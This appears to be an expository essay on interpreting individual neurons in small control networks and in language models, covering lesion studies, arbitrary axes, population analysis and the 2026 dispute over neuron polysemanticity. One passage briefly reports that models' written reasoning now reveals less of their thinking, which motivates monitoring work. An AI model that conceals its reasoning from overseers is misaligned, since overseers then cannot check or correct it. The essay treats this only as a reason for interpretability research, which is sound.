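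Hasani and colleagues tested whether strong responses identify important cells by removing cells one at a time from 128-cell networks. In the carbon dioxide and digit networks, removing a strongly responding cell tended to do more damage. In the protein network, every removal did about the same damage. The researchers counted this as a success too, because its cells had scored roughly equally on their measures. But their table suggests the scores were not equal, since the change in output varied almost as much between cells in the protein network (0.54) as in the digit network (0.58). The measure should therefore have predicted unequal damage in both.

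Ranking cells by the size of their responses can fail partly because it ignores the weights on their outgoing connections, so a cell with a large response and no working outputs would rank near the top. A cell removed from its network also loses the signals from other cells, and those signals may keep it in a range where it behaves quite differently.

The distributions help with comparing whole networks. If a task requires a long memory and a network has no slow cells, something is probably wrong, and a reader can notice this without knowing what each cell does. But a histogram that includes twelve slow cells doesn't show what information those cells store.

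### Too many pairs, or the wrong axes

Larger networks are harder to explain for at least two reasons, and the remedies are different. One is the amount of work. The number of pairs of traces is N(N − 1)/2:

| Neurons | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 11 | 55 |
| 19 | 171 |
| 64 | 2,016 |
| 320 | 51,040 |

At half a minute per plot, a person could look through the worm circuit's pairs in under half an hour, but the 51,040 pairs in a network of 320 neurons would take about 425 hours. A computer can calculate that many correlations in moments, but some unrelated pairs will appear correlated by chance. A test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs would flag at most about one pair in the small network and about 510 in the large one. Stricter thresholds and fresh episodes eliminate most of these false positives. Testing every combination of lesions soon becomes impossible as networks grow, but sampling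 makes Shapley values practical for larger networks.

The other difficulty can arise with only two neurons. Suppose a controller keeps a pendulum upright by twisting its joint, and the correct twist is

u = −10a − 2b

where a is the angle and b is the angular velocity. One network has a neuron that carries a and a neuron that carries b, with outgoing weights of −10 and −2. Another has neurons that carry a + b and a − b, with weights of −6 and −4. The twist is the same:

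−6(a + b) − 4(a − b) = −10a − 2b

The two controllers behave identically in every situation, but their traces differ. Anyone can label the first network's neurons "angle" and "velocity", but neither neuron in the second has a simple name, even though that network uses the same two quantities in the same way. A decision tree that splits on one variable at a time would need many splits to describe a + b, so the second network would also look less interpretable by that standard.

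Lesions don't remove the ambiguity. This is what remains of the twist when one neuron's output is set to zero:

| Silenced neuron | Remaining twist | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2b | Slows the pendulum but doesn't oppose the lean |
| b | −10a | Opposes the lean but doesn't damp the swing |
| a + b | −4a + 4b | Opposes the lean but makes the swings grow |
| a − b | −6a − 6b | Opposes the lean and damps the swing |

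If a strength of 6 is enough to overcome gravity, the second network can still balance without its a − b neuron. But in the intact network both neurons contribute to both parts of the job, so this doesn't mean that the a + b neuron handles balancing alone.

There is nothing special about these two combinations. Let x be the list of signals and w the outgoing weights, and let M be any mixing of the signals that one can undo. Then

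w · x = (w M⁻¹) · (M x)

so a network that carries M x with weights w M⁻¹ produces the same action. The same holds for memory in a linear recurrent network, provided that its internal connections change to match. There are infinitely many such networks. A training method that looks only at the score has no reason to prefer the one with the readable traces.

### When a single neuron is the natural unit

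The ambiguity depends on the neurons being linear, meaning that their outputs are proportional to their inputs. Most artificial neurons apply a curve or a threshold to their own input, and then the choice of axes affects what the network can do. Take a common type that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

| a | b | Outputs of neurons for a and b | Outputs of neurons for a + b and a − b |
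|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |

The first network distinguishes the two situations and the second does not, so no choice of outgoing weights can make the networks equivalent. Because a threshold acts on one neuron at a time, the single neuron is a real unit of the computation rather than an arbitrary axis. But it may still not have a simple meaning. If the task requires a switch when a + b crosses zero, for example, a neuron for a + b is the natural one to have.

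How much this helps depends on how far the signals move along the curve. Suppose the neurons apply tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at ±1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the two versions of the pendulum controller give twists that differ by 0.3 percent. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, they differ by 15 percent. A controller that balances well keeps its signals small, so it spends most of its time in the range where the choice of axes hardly affects its output. A recording of the swing up to the top, or of the response to a hard push, would therefore reveal more about its neurons than a long recording of successful balancing.

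In the worm circuit, a chemical synapse applies a nonlinear function to each sender's voltage separately, while a gap junction is linear. The fixed wiring also helps keep traces readable, because mixing two neurons' signals generally requires connections that carry both signals to both neurons, and the search could not add connections that the worm lacks. This is consistent with the lower correlations in the fully wired CTRNN, but the fully wired liquid network shows that traces can stay readable even when no connections are missing.

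### A chip whose design is known

We can't tell from these arguments how well the usual methods work on a large system, because the correct explanation of a large trained network is seldom available for comparison. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a system that people do understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers and games consoles, and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then analysed the recordings the way neuroscientists analyse recordings from a brain.

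"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated processor in turn and checked whether three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Each of these transistors is part of some simple operation, such as adding two bits, that one game needed and another did not, so it would be a mistake to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

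The recordings were misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although their function is not to represent brightness. Reducing all the recordings to a few shared patterns worked better and picked out real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognise those patterns because they already knew the design. None of the methods revealed the levels at which an engineer would explain the chip, from transistors to logic gates to registers and arithmetic.

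There are good objections to the comparison. Engineers built the chip from identical parts to run any program, and a game is stored in memory, not in the wiring, so the transistors are probably the wrong place to look for the cause of *Donkey Kong*. A trained controller does one job, and its behaviour is stored in its weights, so its parts should be more closely related to what it does. Brains also contain many types of cell and a good deal of noise, so a method suited to them might do badly on a chip.

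The study's recordings were complete, noise-free and as long as needed, as they would be for a software controller, but the explanations were still wrong. Poor recordings therefore don't account for the errors, and more data would not have fixed them.

### Following the whole population

If the axes are arbitrary, it makes sense to study the neurons together. Population analysis treats the activity of all N neurons at one moment as a point in N-dimensional space, which traces a path during an episode. Principal component analysis, the most common method, finds the direction in which the path varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Often a few directions account for nearly all the variation, so the path can be drawn.

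The two pendulum networks show why this helps. Suppose that a has a variance of 4 and b a variance of 1, and that they are uncorrelated. In the network with separate neurons, the main direction is a, with 80 percent of the variance. In the other network, both neurons have a variance of 5 and neither stands out. Their covariance is 3, and the analysis finds that the sum of the two neurons accounts for 80 percent of the variance. That sum is 2a. The same description of the network comes out of two quite different sets of traces. (This works exactly because a + b and a − b amount to a rotation of the axes and a change of scale. A more lopsided mixture would change the result.)

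One can also lesion a direction instead of a neuron. Subtracting a from both neurons in the second network removes the angle and leaves b and −b. The twist is then −6b + 4b, or −2b, the same as after silencing the angle neuron in the first network.

In a walking or running machine, the network's activity follows a path that is roughly a loop, repeated with each stride. A push knocks the activity off the loop, and the way it returns shows how the network recovers, even if several hundred neurons take part and none has a recognisable role. Severino and colleagues did something similar with three neurons and their attractors, but nobody could map all the attractors of a large network.

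*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares 13 cells of the driving network with the 64 cells of an LSTM. It plots each cell against the steering output, then applies principal component analysis to each group. The colour of each point shows the steering angle. Such plots can show whether the activity of the whole group follows a simple path as the car turns, regardless of what the individual cells do.

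The method has the same weakness as judging neurons by their variability, because a direction with 1 percent of the variance can determine the action if the outgoing weights amplify it. Any machine that repeats a movement can also easily produce a smooth loop, because its sensor readings repeat too. A clear picture of the population therefore needs testing just as much as a clear trace does.

### The dispute over neurons in language models

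Most research on whether single neurons mean anything has studied networks far larger than any controller discussed here. The standard objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When its activity is high, you can't tell from the trace alone which of the two is in the picture.

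The usual explanation has been superposition: the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own pattern of activity. Two neurons can hold three signals like this:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a signal, a later neuron multiplies the two activities by that signal's pattern, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and zero for A and C. When A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme works as long as the signals rarely occur together, and it leaves both neurons responding to several unrelated signals.

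*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for example when the network's features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. The network with a + b and a − b is an example, since it has two neurons for two signals but each neuron still mixes both.

Because of superposition, many researchers gave up on neurons and trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity up into cleaner features. Cammarata, who had helped find the early examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was a misreading. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1 and blamed its messy last layers on faults in the architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons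 in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both the cat and the car detects a V shape they share.

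For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata says the 90 percent figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one accepts as a single job, and describes the essay it comes from as informal and a working hypothesis.

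Other experiments support parts of the case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (John, the Gospel writer). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts involved many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact.

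*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, makes more cautious claims. It studied a model in which a router sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some were truly polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

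*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token, a word or part of a word, under the same 2.9 percent limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, 286,000 labels would be too many for anyone to read and understand as an explanation of one token.

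Other critics doubt the essay's larger promise. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works. These objections and the 90 percent figure can all be right, because labeling most neurons doesn't explain how they produce an answer together.

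*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain a network's mechanisms. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate actual misbehaviour and to monitor models whose written reasoning now reveals less of their thinking. This change mainly reflects a judgement about urgency, and it doesn't settle whether neurons are the right unit of explanation.

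### What carries over to a controller

The advice to look at outputs carries over, but it is less informative for a steering controller, which has a single output. A driving neuron might be active when the road bends left and also when the car has drifted to the right of its lane. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but the car needs to steer left in both cases, and that may be the neuron's only job. A language model chooses among many thousands of words, so "makes John more likely" is a narrow description of a neuron's effect. In a steering controller, every useful neuron pushes the wheel left or right, so sorting neurons by that effect alone would make nearly all of them look as if they had a single job. The method should work better one step earlier, by following what a neuron does to each of the command neurons.

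Superposition is probably less of a problem in small controllers, because it relies on signals that are usually absent, and a pendulum's angle and velocity are almost never zero. Mixed axes are the more likely cause of unreadable traces there. Superposition is more plausible in driving, where tunnels, junctions and pedestrians appear only occasionally and a network could use the same neurons to represent them.

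Tigges and colleagues could ignore most activations in language models because most were weak at any given moment. This works badly for small controllers, because in a circuit of eleven neurons a weak signal may be the one that keeps the pole balanced. The language models' neurons also have no time constants of their own, whereas a controller's neuron may be responding to something that happened half a second ago.

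Wang and colleagues proposed monitoring a single neuron in their simulated runner to warn of failure. Results from language models suggest that this could work, but that a classifier trained on all of the runner's neurons would work better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Training a classifier for the runner would require labelled recordings of falls.

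Tigges and colleagues' method of checking their descriptions may be the most useful thing to borrow. AI agents write a short description of a neuron, and a second model uses it to predict whether the neuron will be active in a new passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time, although telling passages that activate the neuron from random text is fairly easy. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's strong activity from the description alone, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did much the same by hand when they replaced a foraging agent's command neuron with a simple rule about meals. The test is stricter for a controller than for a language model reading a fixed text, because each error in the simulated neuron moves the car or the pole, and the description must then work in a situation that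 the original neuron might never have produced.
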